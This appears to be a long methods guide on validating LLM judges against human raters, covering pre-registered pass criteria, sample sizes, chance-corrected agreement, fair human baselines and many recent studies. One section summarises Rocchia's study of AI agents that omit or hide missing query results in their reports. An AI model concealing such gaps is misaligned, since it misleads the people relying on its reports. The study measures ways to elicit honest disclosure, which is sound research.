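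Raw agreement was just as misleading in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026). The paper tested whether language models could replace people in checking BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is supposed to be grammatical. The models agreed with the majority of a separate group of people on 93.7–95.3% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9–20% of the pairs with faulty labels, while a single person caught 47%. Because only 5.5% of the labels were faulty, missing most of them barely lowered agreement.

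The paper also states a "kill condition", which would have been met if the best model had matched the five-person panel on a score that combines catching faulty labels with avoiding false alarms. No model scored better than one person.

### What to write down

For the magazine's judge, the plan might look like this:

| Choice | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judge | The exact model version, full prompt and reasoning settings |
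| Items | 178 pairs of excerpts, drawn by a published script, none of them used to write the prompt |
| Exclusions | Readers who prefer the story with shuffled paragraphs more than once in ten checks |
| Ties | Drop a pair if most readers call it equal; count a tie from the judge as a mismatch |
| Primary statistic | Share of pairs on which the judge picks the excerpt that most readers picked |
| Pass bar | Agreement above 60%, by a one-sided test at the 5% level |
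| Controls that must succeed | Readers recognise the shuffled story; the judge keeps its verdict after at least 90% of sham edits |
| If the judge fails | "We found no adequate evidence that the judge tracks readers' preferences", and the magazine does not use it |

The passing threshold needs a justification. Here, the judge could be required to beat the agreement that a surface-only baseline reached on similar pairs, so that it can't pass just by choosing the longer excerpt.

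The tie rule needs to be set before the key is opened because it can change whether a result passes. In the face-recognition study by Al-Edreesi and colleagues, dropping the undecided answers would have raised one result from 50% to 84%, turning a failure into a pass at a threshold of 60%.

The plan should name the model version because providers update and withdraw models. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) is a pre-registered study, meaning that its dated plan was deposited before the results were collected. It tested 12 judges on Brazilian and American student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer models. In all five pairs, the newer model differed from the older one in how severely it marked. One provider also restricted access to a judge during the study, so a plan should state what happens if the chosen version becomes unavailable partway through.

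Failed controls need their own entry because they can mean different things. A judge that reacts to sham edits has failed. But if the readers can't recognise when a story's paragraphs have been shuffled, the comparison has failed and gives no information about the judge. If the team doesn't write this down before the key is opened, it can blame the readers for any result it dislikes.

The plan should also limit what a pass covers. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) recommends tying a validation to a defined outcome, a target set of cases, an audit sample and particular versions of the judge and the rating process. In its case study, automatic scoring overstated one difference between two prompts by 0.07 relative to the main human rater. A plan that covered only the judge's overall accuracy would not have tested for that error.

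### How many pairs the test needs

The number of pairs depends on the bar, the agreement the team hopes for, and the risks it will accept. Suppose the judge must beat 60% agreement with blinded readers, and the team hopes that its true agreement is 70%. The team accepts a 5% chance of passing a judge that is really at 60%. It wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing a judge that is really at 70%. The usual approximation is

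n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the bar and p₁ is the hoped-for agreement. The constants come from the normal distribution: z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power. This gives

n = [1.645 × 0.490 + 0.842 × 0.458]² / 0.10² ≈ 142

To pass, the judge must match the readers on at least 95 of the 142 pairs (67%), since 0.6 × 142 + 1.645 × √(142 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 94.8. Matching on 64% would not be enough to show that the judge beats 60%.

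By exact calculation, a judge with a true match rate of 60% has about a 5.5% chance of reaching 95 matches. A team that wants to hold this chance strictly below 5% would collect 143 pairs and require 96 matches, which brings it just under 5% and keeps the power at about 80%.

Several common complications raise the number:

| Complication | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| None | 142 |
| Readers call 20% of pairs equal, and the team drops them | 178 |
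| Five pairs come from each source, with a correlation of 0.2 | 256 |
| The readers' majority verdict is wrong on 10% of pairs | 403 |
| Readers favour one system in 65% of pairs | 548 |

The last row has the largest effect on the required sample size. A program that always picks the favoured system would pass a threshold of 60%, so the threshold is raised to 65%. This halves the distance to 70%, which roughly quadruples the sample required.

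If readers' errors are independent of the judge's, they pull the judge's measured agreement towards 50%. For example, a judge that picks the truly better excerpt 70% of the time will match readers who err on 10% of pairs only 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for human error under a similar assumption when the human error rates are known. If the judge and the readers share errors, measured agreement can be too high.

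Pairs from the same source, such as five excerpts from one story, tend to succeed or fail together. If each source supplies five pairs and their results have a correlation of 0.2, the formula that Kohli applied to panels of judges multiplies the required sample by 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. Taking one pair from each of 142 stories would avoid the increase.

Small samples mostly cause good judges to fail. With 50 pairs, a judge would need 37 matches to pass, and one whose true agreement is 70% would reach that only 33% of the time. If the team lowered the threshold to compensate, it would pass more bad judges.

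A test set can be so small that no result can pass. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) looks for the largest share of an AI agent's work that a judge can decide alone while keeping its error rate within a set limit, such as 10%. One of its datasets had only 13 test tasks, too few for any guarantee. A judge that errs 10% of the time would get all 13 right in about a quarter of such tests, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a judge's error rate is below 10%.

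### Where to spend scarce labels

Too few human labels can also lead a team to choose the wrong judge. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, chose between DeepSeek and Claude as its judge. The two disagreed on 252 of 3,000 responses. One researcher labelled all 252 without seeing either verdict and agreed with DeepSeek on about three in five.

Only items on which the two judges disagree help decide which judge is closer to people, because on every other item both are right or both are wrong. A random sample contains few of these items. If people side with the better judge in 60% of disagreements and a coin toss settles ties, the risk of choosing the worse judge is roughly as follows.

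| Labels | Disagreements among them | Chance of choosing the worse judge |
|---|---|---|
| 50 at random | 4 | 35% |
| 150 at random | 13 | 23% |
| 500 at random | 42 | 10% |
| All 252 disagreements | 252 | under 0.1% |

The researcher also labelled 252 of the responses on which the judges agreed, because disagreements alone would not show how accurate either judge is, and weighted the two groups by how common they were. With this weighting, DeepSeek matched the human labels on 91.4% of verdicts and Claude on 90.0%. Without it, DeepSeek's figure would have been about 77%, because half the sample came from the harder cases, where the judges disagreed. The gap between the judges is small, so choosing the worse one here would have lowered accuracy only slightly.

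A team with one judge instead needs to estimate the judge's quality from as few labels as possible. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends dividing the items into groups and collecting more labels from groups where human verdicts vary more. The team has to predict that variation from the judge's scores before it has any labels. If the prediction is wrong, a group that contributes much of the uncertainty can get too few labels, and the estimate can be worse than if the labels had been split in proportion to group size.

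Giving experts the items on which the judge is least certain is also unreliable. In simulations reported in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026), this rule lost much of its advantage over random selection in some conditions. Ranking items by how much a new label was expected to reduce the error did as well as a rule given the true values. Those values aren't known in real data, so a cautious team should keep some expert labels on randomly chosen items as a check on any such rule.

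Labels can also be sparse when different people rate different items and few items have the same raters. *AltRA-Test* (2026) offers a test for this case, which checks whether agreement in a mixed panel of people and a language model is acceptably close to agreement among people alone. About 100 items were often enough. The result depended more on the dataset than on the judge or the prompting method, so a judge that passes on one task still needs to be tested on the next.

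### Rules that removed a claim

Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, set a rule that human labels could only remove claims, not create them. The study replicated and extended earlier work on AI agents that hide problems in their reports. Each of 100 logs contained a query whose results never arrived, followed by a question that only those results could answer. Rocchia tested whether a model would report that the results were missing more often if it also had to fill in a structured record of unresolved matters.

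An LLM judge, Claude Opus, coded the answers and records. Rocchia then labelled a sample without seeing which condition each item came from. The rules removed a claim if the human labels reversed its direction or made it statistically insignificant. They also removed it if Rocchia agreed with the judge on less than 80% of any category with at least ten items.

The first result held up, with the judge finding an admission of the gap in the record for 29 of 100 logs, compared with 5 of 100 for a simpler record. Rocchia agreed with 29 of 30 sampled verdicts. The second phase compared the request for a record with the instruction "Be honest in your response." In four logs, the judge found that only the answer given under the honesty instruction properly flagged the gap.

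| Judge's verdict on the answer | Rocchia agreed |
|---|---|
| Omitted the gap | 15 of 15 |
| Mentioned it but answered anyway | 14 of 15 |
| Flagged that it could not answer | 11 of 15 |

The pooled result is 40 of 45, or 89%, which would have met the threshold, but the category that decided the comparison reached only 73%. Rocchia confirmed one of the four decisive verdicts and claimed neither an effect nor the absence of one.

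The one-way rule mattered because Rocchia had designed the record and was the only human rater. The human labels changed the net difference from four logs in favour of the honesty instruction to one in favour of the record, and the rule prevented this change from counting as evidence for Rocchia's design. The rule does not stop a rater with a stake in the outcome from removing an unwelcome result by disagreeing with the judge. This mattered little here because the four-log difference was already not significant (p = 0.125).

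Fifteen items per category is also a small sample. A judge that is right 70% of the time would still get at least 12 of 15 right in about 30% of such samples.

Rocchia published the protocol, code, prompts and logs before the first measured run, and a program confirmed before each later stage that they had not changed. In the first phase, the human labels and the results went online together, so outsiders can't confirm which came first. In the second phase, the labels went online about nine minutes before the results.

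### Registered comparisons and a dated list of additions

Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, registered three blind evaluations, covering 1,885 pairs of crystals in all, before running them. They used a model of experts' preferences to steer an AI system that proposes new crystals towards those with flat electronic bands, in which the electrons' energy hardly changes with their momentum. They then compared the steered system's crystals with those of the unsteered system. A rater who did not know which system had produced which crystal judged each pair, and a formula scored how flat each crystal's bands were.

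They had named the main version as the primary comparison before any results of that evaluation existed. In that comparison, the rater preferred the steered crystal in 64.9% of decided pairs, and the formula ranked it higher in 56.5%. Ties may explain part of this gap, because the rater's figure falls to 60.5% if each tie counts as half a win.

Naming the main comparison in advance mattered because the study tested four versions.

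| Version | Blinded rater | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Steered, checked expert votes (primary) | 64.9% | 56.5% |
| Steered, all votes | 54.7% | 52.4% |
| Retrained, checked votes | 60.5% | 50.5% |
| Retrained, all votes | 55.0% | 57.9% |

Someone free to choose which result to report after the key was opened could have said that the formula understates human preference by ten points or that it overstates it by three. The two retrained versions had only 76 and 80 decided pairs, so chance could explain much of that difference.

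The researchers also checked the blinding. The rater's choices did not drift detectably over time or favour one side of the screen. Some pairs were secretly repeated, and the rater chose the same way in all 47 that they decided both times. These checks would detect carelessness, but not whether the rater, who was one of the researchers, could recognise the steered system's crystals.

In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, Yin (2026) trained a model to refuse to act on claims that the evidence doesn't support. A table in the paper separates what Yin fixed on 1 September 2026, before the formal results, from tests added over the following week and interpretations written later.

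The separation is useful because the main result, a rise from 25% to 100%, comes from a test that Yin added three or four days after the original plan. That test used prompts that simply told the model to act. When a prompt instead invited the model to evaluate a claim, the untrained model already refused correctly 75–85% of the time, which left little room for improvement. A reader who saw only the word "pre-registered" would give the main result too much weight. The dates come from Yin's own records, which no outside body certified.

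As a placebo, Yin also trained one version of the model on claims matched with the wrong answers. The automatic judge, which had also supplied the training reward, scored 56.2% of this version's responses as correct, while blinded raters scored only 5.0% as correct. This gap is strong evidence that the automatic judge is unreliable, but it is not a validation against human judgment, because the blinded raters were language models, whose versions Yin did not record.

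### Room for exploration

Researchers can fix the failure tests in advance and still run unplanned analyses, as long as they don't count those analyses as the test. Researchers often object that fixed tests are too rigid for early work, when nobody yet knows how a judge will fail. The objection has some force if the plan forbids unplanned analyses. Chen and colleagues found a better way of grouping their edits only after seeing the results, and they would have missed it under such a plan.

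The usual solution is to divide the items into a development set and a test set. The team can do anything with the development set, such as rewriting the prompt, trying different statistics or looking for surprising errors, but it leaves the test set untouched until the plan is final. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* treats it as a form of cheating to tune the judge on the items used for the final estimate, even informally by looking over the disagreements and adjusting the prompt. The judge then fits those items better than new ones, and the team underestimates the judge's error.

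The development and test sets must differ enough that a prompt can't succeed on the test just because it was tuned on the same material. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether judges notice when a document relies on rules that have since been replaced. Its two sets have no replaced clauses in common.

Two of its researchers also checked the test set's reference answers blind before sealing it. They agreed on the decision in 80% of the 20 cases that both labelled, but on the exact set of clauses behind it in only 15%. Some of the disagreement over clauses came from notation, and several sets of clauses could support the same decision. A team that discovers this before sealing the test set can choose the decision as its primary outcome without having to defend a change of plan.

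Raters have to label a second set of items, which is a burden when they are doctors or lawyers. The development set can be small because it is meant to expose problems, not to estimate rates precisely. Rocchia's final pilot used ten pairs of logs, all outside the 100 in the study.

The team can also leave the size of the test open if the plan allows for it. With an ordinary test, checking the result after every batch and stopping at the first pass gives a bad judge many chances to pass by luck. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops a method whose error guarantee is designed to hold whenever the team stops, and which lets the team use earlier results to choose which items to send to people. The team still has to decide in advance on the passing threshold and the rule for choosing items.

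If the judge fails and the team rewrites the prompt after studying its mistakes, those test items become development data, and the team needs new items to test the revised judge.

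## Comparing the judge with people

Once the team opens the key, the planned test gives a pass or a fail. The team still has to find out how large the judge's errors are, whether a person would have made fewer, and which kinds of item cause them.

### Agreement beyond chance

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 models from nine companies as judges on three public sets of response pairs, collecting about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench labels the response people preferred, JudgeBench labels the correct one, and RewardBench pairs a good response with a worse one. The table gives raw agreement with the labels, then kappa.

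| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 / 0.511 | 0.964 / 0.841 | 0.956 / 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.848 / 0.489 | 0.956 / 0.875 | 0.943 / 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 / 0.465 | 0.664 / 0.283 | 0.892 / 0.769 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.810 / 0.406 | 0.645 / 0.289 | 0.829 / 0.616 |
| Average gap, all 21 judges | 38.6 points | 23.7 points | 10.2 points |

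On MT-Bench, the gap between raw agreement and kappa ran from 34 to 41 points. Chance agreement can explain only a small part of this gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. MT-Bench has three possible verdicts (first, second or tie), so chance agreement is about one third. Correcting Gemini's raw agreement of 0.849 for that would give a kappa of 0.77, but the reported kappa is 0.51. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. The raw figure leaves out every pair that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them, and a kappa of 0.51 implies raw agreement of only about 0.67 over all pairs. A team should therefore calculate both figures on the same items so that it can tell how much of the gap is due to chance.

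The choice of benchmark mattered as much as the choice of statistic. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The judges' kappa scores spanned 13.5 points on MT-Bench and 60 points on JudgeBench, so small differences on MT-Bench moved a judge several places.

Repeating the judgments was no help in finding biased judges. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts on every run, with a repeat reliability of 0.992. Yet reversing the order of the two responses changed 19% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench. From these results, Norman and colleagues derive a minimum protocol for anyone about to use a judge:

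1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha beside raw agreement, and treat the corrected figure as the main result.
2. Show every pair in both orders and measure position bias, which is how far the first position's share of wins departs from one half.
3. Run the judge at least three times on the same items, at the setting that makes its output least random.
4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
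5. If repeat reliability exceeds 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The measure of position bias can miss reversals, because those in opposite directions cancel out. MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020 and would pass easily, but swapping the order changed 18% of its MT-Bench verdicts, nearly as many as for Qwen. Some of those changes were ordinary variation between runs, since MiniMax was less repeatable. Counting the changed verdicts as well would fix this problem. The protocol also relies on public benchmarks, so a judge can pass without being compared with people on the quality the team cares about. The judges ran with their reasoning switched off or cut short where possible, so the results may understate what they can do.

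Kappa depends on the mix of verdicts, so a few disagreements can pull it close to zero when nearly all items deserve the same verdict. For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa and reports PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. When there are two possible verdicts, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus 1. AC1 uses an estimate of chance agreement that stays low when the verdicts are lopsided.

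These substitutes can hide the fault that kappa reveals. In the earlier worked case, the judge and a program that passes everything both had raw agreement of 0.85, but their kappas were 0.32 and 0. PABAK is 0.70 for both, and AC1 is higher for the program (0.83) than for the judge (0.81). It is safer to report kappa with two rates, the percentage of human-passed items that the judge also passed and the percentage of human-failed items that it also failed. These rates were 94% and 33% for the judge, and 100% and 0% for the program.

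### A fair human reference

A kappa of 0.5 could be excellent or poor, depending on how well a person would have done on the same items. To find out, a validation has to score the person and the judge against the same target. Many instead score the judge against the average of several raters, then compare the result with the agreement between single raters. The average is an easier target because the raters' individual errors partly cancel out.

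If a judge correlates with one rater at r, and the raters correlate with one another at h, the judge's correlation with the average of k raters is

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)h))

In the task-quality ratings from Mukherjee and colleagues' agreement triple, the judge's agreement with a single rater (r) was 0.418, and the agreement between two raters (h) was 0.474. Measuring the same judge against the average of three raters would raise its figure to 0.519. Comparing 0.519 with 0.474 would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that the judge had outperformed people.

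To make the comparison fair, the team holds out one rater, averages the other raters' scores, and correlates both the held-out rater's scores and the judge's scores with that average. It repeats this for every rater, then takes the mean correlation for the held-out raters and for the judge. On task quality, Mukherjee and colleagues' version of this comparison gave 0.55 for a held-out person and 0.49 for a single judge. Alternatively, the team can treat the judge as one more rater and compare agreement in judge-person pairs with agreement in person-person pairs. The average is still the better target for estimating how closely the judge matches what the raters have in common, provided that the human correlation is also computed against it.

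*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applied this to published studies of LLM judges in software engineering. In one, nine students had rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code. The judge, Mistral Large, agreed with the students' median at an alpha of 0.28, while the students agreed with one another at only 0.23, so the judge appeared to do better than the students. But a held-out student agreed with the median of the other eight at 0.40, which put the judge behind, though the gap was small enough to be due to chance. This comparison still slightly favored the judge, because its target was the median of nine students rather than eight.

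### The alternative annotator test

A fair comparison gives two numbers, but the team still has to decide whether the judge is good enough to replace a person. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns that decision into a statistical test. The test needs at least three raters and a random sample of items. Calderon et al. suggest 50 to 100 items.

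1. Set one rater aside.
2. For each item, find the share of the remaining raters who gave the same answer as the judge, and the share who gave the same answer as the rater set aside.
3. Count how often the judge's share is at least as high as the rater's. This is the judge's advantage probability. Count the reverse to get the rater's. A tie counts for both.
4. Subtract a cost allowance, ε, from the rater's probability, because human labels cost more. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's probability is higher than what remains.
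5. Repeat this for every rater, and tighten the significance limits to allow for running several related tests.
6. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of raters the judge beats. The judge passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each mark 100 story excerpts as pass or fail. All three agree on 70 excerpts, and the judge's mark differs from theirs on 8 of those. On the other 30, one rater disagrees with the other two: Ana on 6, Ben on 10 and Cara on 14. The judge's mark matches the majority on 4, 8 and 12 of these, respectively.

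When Ana is set aside, her answer is closer than the judge's to Ben's and Cara's on the 8 excerpts where the judge disagreed with all three people. The judge's answer is closer on the 4 where it agreed with Ben and Cara but Ana did not. The other 88 are ties, either because Ana and the judge gave the same answer or because Ben and Cara disagreed with each other. The team has set ε at 0.10.

| Rater set aside | Rater closer | Judge closer | Rater's probability | Judge's probability | p-value | Judge wins? |
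|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.043 | No |
| Ben | 8 | 8 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.007 | Yes |
| Cara | 8 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.001 | Yes |

Ana's p-value is below the usual limit of 0.05 but above 0.027, the limit the correction sets for the largest of the three p-values. The judge beats two of the three raters, so its winning rate is 0.67 and it passes.

This result depends on the allowance, ε. The judge did exactly as well as Ben and "beat" him only because the test subtracted 0.10 from his score. With an allowance of 0.05, the judge would beat nobody, and its winning rate would fall from 0.67 to 0. The team therefore has to fix ε in the plan before it opens the key. A judge that passes can also still be wrong about clear cases. This judge contradicted a unanimous panel on 8 excerpts out of 70, or 11%.

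A panel of unreliable raters is easier to beat. If three raters tossed coins, a judge that also tossed a coin would do as well as each of them on average, and with 500 items and an allowance of 0.10 it would usually pass. *AltRA-Test*, the successor for items that different people have rated, therefore advises running such a test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. By default, it lets disagreement rise by up to 10% when the judge's labels replace one person's. If people agree at 0.60, disagreement may rise from 0.40 to 0.44, so agreement has to stay above 0.56. If they agree at only 0.09, disagreement may rise from 0.91 to 1.00, so a panel that includes the judge could pass with almost no agreement beyond chance.

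Results under both tests vary widely. Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four prompting methods, and on nine of ten datasets at least one combination passed. With up to 24 attempts per dataset, some of those passes may have been due to chance. In *AltRA-Test*, which covers 18 newer and older models, judges passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings. Choosing the best of five prompting methods for each pairing raised that to 95, but some of the increase may also be due to chance.

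The original test also needs each rater to label a fair number of items, because it runs a separate test on every rater. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 raters judged ten pairs each, which was far too few for those tests, so the winning rate was meaningless. The paper instead reported the average advantage probability, which pools all the raters. That figure is useful for comparing judges, but it doesn't give the pass or fail result that the full test does.

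### Items on which people disagree

An overall figure mixes items with an obvious answer and items that divide people, and a judge can do well on one kind and badly on the other. He et al. sorted items by how closely the raters had agreed. In one of their datasets, six people and GPT-4 had rated, from 0 to 4, how well 400 commit messages (a programmer's notes on a change to code) explained the reason for the change. The last three columns give alphas.

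| Spread of the six ratings | Share of messages | GPT-4 with people's median | People with one another | Held-out person with the others' median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 21% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Within one point | 29% | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Two points or more | 50% | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| All messages | – | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

On the contested half, GPT-4 scores 0.63 and people score 0.40. GPT-4's lead shrinks to 0.06 when measured against a held-out person, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

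Sorting by disagreement also distorts the comparison. A message is in the contested group because these six people disagreed about it, which automatically lowers their agreement but has no such effect on the judge. The top row has the reverse problem, since people score 1.00 there by definition. To remove this effect, He and colleagues had three of the raters sort the messages and used only the other three for the comparison, which shrank GPT-4's lead on the contested messages to 0.03.

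On contested summaries of code, GPT-4-turbo beat the human reference for accuracy and completeness by 0.43. In their most telling control, the researchers put a person in the judge's place and let the other two raters' disagreement decide which summaries were contested. That person appeared to beat the human reference by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was 0.26 and 0.30. A claim that a judge is better than people on hard cases therefore needs this kind of check, because an ordinary rater can appear better too.

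The results on uncontested items are stronger evidence against the judges. GPT-4 still scored significantly below a held-out person on the messages where five other raters agreed, even though using those five to sort the messages meant that the held-out person no longer scored 1.00 automatically. Three newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) did not consistently do better, but they used prompts that the original studies had chosen for older models.

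A judge's agreement with people can also differ by criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested LLM judges that rated how chatbots respond to users with symptoms of psychosis. Across seven criteria, such as whether a reply validated a delusion, three judges had kappas of 0.56 to 0.75 with the human consensus. For single criteria, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. The overall kappa could therefore badly mislead a clinic that cares mainly about one criterion.

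### Questions the judge cannot answer itself

A judge that grades correctness may be unable to answer the question correctly itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 200 questions, 160 of them about business and finance. Experts wrote or corrected a reference answer for each question and graded 1,200 responses from six models. Five of those models also served as judges, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

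The table gives GPT-4o's kappa with the experts when it had to pick the correct response from a pair.

| Reference answer in the prompt | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Giving GPT-4o the expert's answer raised its kappa on the hard questions from 0.30 to 0.83. Most of the gap between 0.78 and 0.30 therefore came from GPT-4o not having the answer, rather than from hard questions producing responses that are hard to grade. The other four judges showed the same pattern. With expert answers, the small Qwen 2.5 7B graded more accurately than GPT-4o did without them.

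These judges are old, and current models would get fewer of the questions wrong. The split is still useful because a judge usually has to grade systems about as capable as itself on questions that are hard for all of them. A team can have the judge answer each test question, mark those answers against the key, and report agreement separately for the questions it got right and those it got wrong.

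Supplying reference answers is the obvious remedy, provided that somebody checks them. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' overall kappa fell from 0.46 without a reference to 0.21 with one that experts had deliberately corrupted. It was 0.61 with references that GPT-4o had written and people had confirmed as correct, and 0.69 with references written by experts. Checking a model's answers may therefore be nearly as good as writing new ones.

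### Bad outputs that the judge accepts

A judge can err by rejecting good work or accepting bad work. Where most work is good, raw agreement depends almost entirely on how often the judge rejects good work. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students, then judge one another's feedback. People labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, for example because it suggested a wrong fix or described code that wasn't there.

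Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Since 92.5% of the feedback was valid, a judge at exactly those rates would agree with people on 0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25 = 91% of items and have a kappa of about 0.24. A program that accepts everything would agree on 92.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback (53.5%), but it also rejected the most valid feedback (16%).

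Voting didn't solve the problem. A majority of the 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, because most judges accepted most of the errors. Letting any four judges veto an item raised this to 30.9%, while the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The researchers chose the threshold of four using the human labels, so it would need to be tested again before being used elsewhere.

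If the two rates are known and stable, a team can correct the overall pass rate even though it can't correct individual verdicts. When a share g of the outputs is valid, the judge will pass

pass rate = g × (share of valid outputs accepted) + (1 − g) × (share of invalid outputs accepted)

If a judge passes 94.4% of outputs, the rates above imply that 92.5% are valid. This correction is sensitive to small errors when the judge is so lenient. The judge accepts 96% of valid outputs and 75% of invalid ones, a difference of only 21 points, so an error of 1 point in the measured pass rate shifts the estimate of g by almost 5 points. Jain and colleagues got better results by fitting the rates of all 14 judges together, using human labels for five of the feedback-writing models. Their largest error in estimating g was 1.2 points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge. Their method assumes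 that each judge is equally lenient toward every system, which may not hold for a new system that makes unfamiliar mistakes.

Each split leaves fewer items per group. One of He and colleagues' groups contained only nine pieces of code, too few to support any conclusion about the judge. The team should name in its plan the splits it cares about and collect enough items for each.

### A legal study and a scientific one

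Two recent studies with similar aims reached opposite conclusions about their LLM judges. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse 22 free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three LLM judges rated how comprehensively each analysis covered the four steps of the Court's reasoning. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models propose formulas to fit scientific data and used LLM judges to check the formulas.

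| | Legal reasoning | Scientific laws |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge decided | How comprehensive each step was, from 1 to 5 | Whether a formula met each listed requirement, or how much of a known formula it recovered |
| Outputs | One model, three prompts | 14 models of very different ability |
| Human reference | Average of three law students | Majority of five experts |
| Judge with people | Rank correlation of 0.16 to 0.33 | Kappa of 0.77 to 0.84 |
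| People with one another | Alpha of 0.09 | A range that includes the judges' kappas |

The legal judges agreed with one another on comprehensiveness at an alpha of 0.41, compared with 0.09 for the students. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not valid, because they follow a pattern that models share but people don't. However, the judges weren't reliable on conciseness, where their alpha was 0.08 and the students' was 0.11.

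The second half may also be too harsh. When alpha among three raters is only 0.09, their average is mostly noise, and even a judge that perfectly tracked what they had in common would correlate with it at about 0.48. In the matched comparison, by the formula above, a held-out student would correlate with the average of the other two at roughly 0.12. The three judges would reach about 0.14, 0.20 and 0.28 against the same target, so none did worse than a student. These figures are rough because alpha also penalises differences in strictness, and the students' rank correlations may have been higher than 0.09. They suggest that the students' ratings were too noisy to show whether the judges were any good.

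Raina and colleagues attribute the low alphas to ratings bunched at the top of the scale, and point out that the students were within one point of each other 87% of the time. But when most ratings are 4 or 5, nearly any two will be within one point, so the 87% is weak evidence of agreement. All the analyses came from one capable model, so the students may have had few real differences to detect. Adding some deliberately poor analyses would have shown whether the students could recognise one. However, the students and the judges all ranked the three prompts in the same order, so the judges may be adequate for choosing a prompt even if not for scoring single analyses.

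The scientific study differed in almost every relevant respect. Its main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, could run code to test whether a formula met a requirement, such as giving sensible results outside the range of the data. The requirements came from published papers, and people had checked the critical ones in advance. The formulas also ranged from excellent to useless, which makes agreement easier to reach and to measure. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which of them accounts for the difference.

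Huang and colleagues' result is also slightly weaker than it looks. They scored each judge against the majority of five experts but compared the experts with one another in pairs, which made it easier for the judges to score well. The kappa of 0.84 for recovering a known formula also gives partial credit for near misses. A held-out expert scored the same way as the judges might have beaten them, though probably not by much with kappas this high.

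### What low human agreement allows a team to conclude

The ceiling in the legal study applies to any validation. Suppose k raters correlate with one another at h, and their errors are independent. Then even a judge that perfectly tracks what they share can correlate with their average at no more than √(kh / (1 + (k − 1)h)).

| Correlation between raters | Ceiling with 3 raters | Ceiling with 10 raters |
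|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

With three raters, a correlation of 0.45 would be close to perfect in the first row and poor in the last. A team can divide the judge's correlation by the ceiling to estimate how it would do against noiseless ratings, but the estimate is unstable when human agreement is low. If the true correlation between raters in the legal study were 0.20 instead of 0.09, the best judge's 0.33 would fall from 69% of the ceiling to 50%. The study's 22 cases are too few to distinguish well between those possibilities.

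Adding raters raises the limit on the judge's measured agreement with people if the raters' disagreement is random error. If they disagree because they want different things, as readers of fiction often do, a larger panel gives a more precise average that may not match any single reader's taste. Before adding raters, the team should check whether agreement is higher within groups of raters than across them.

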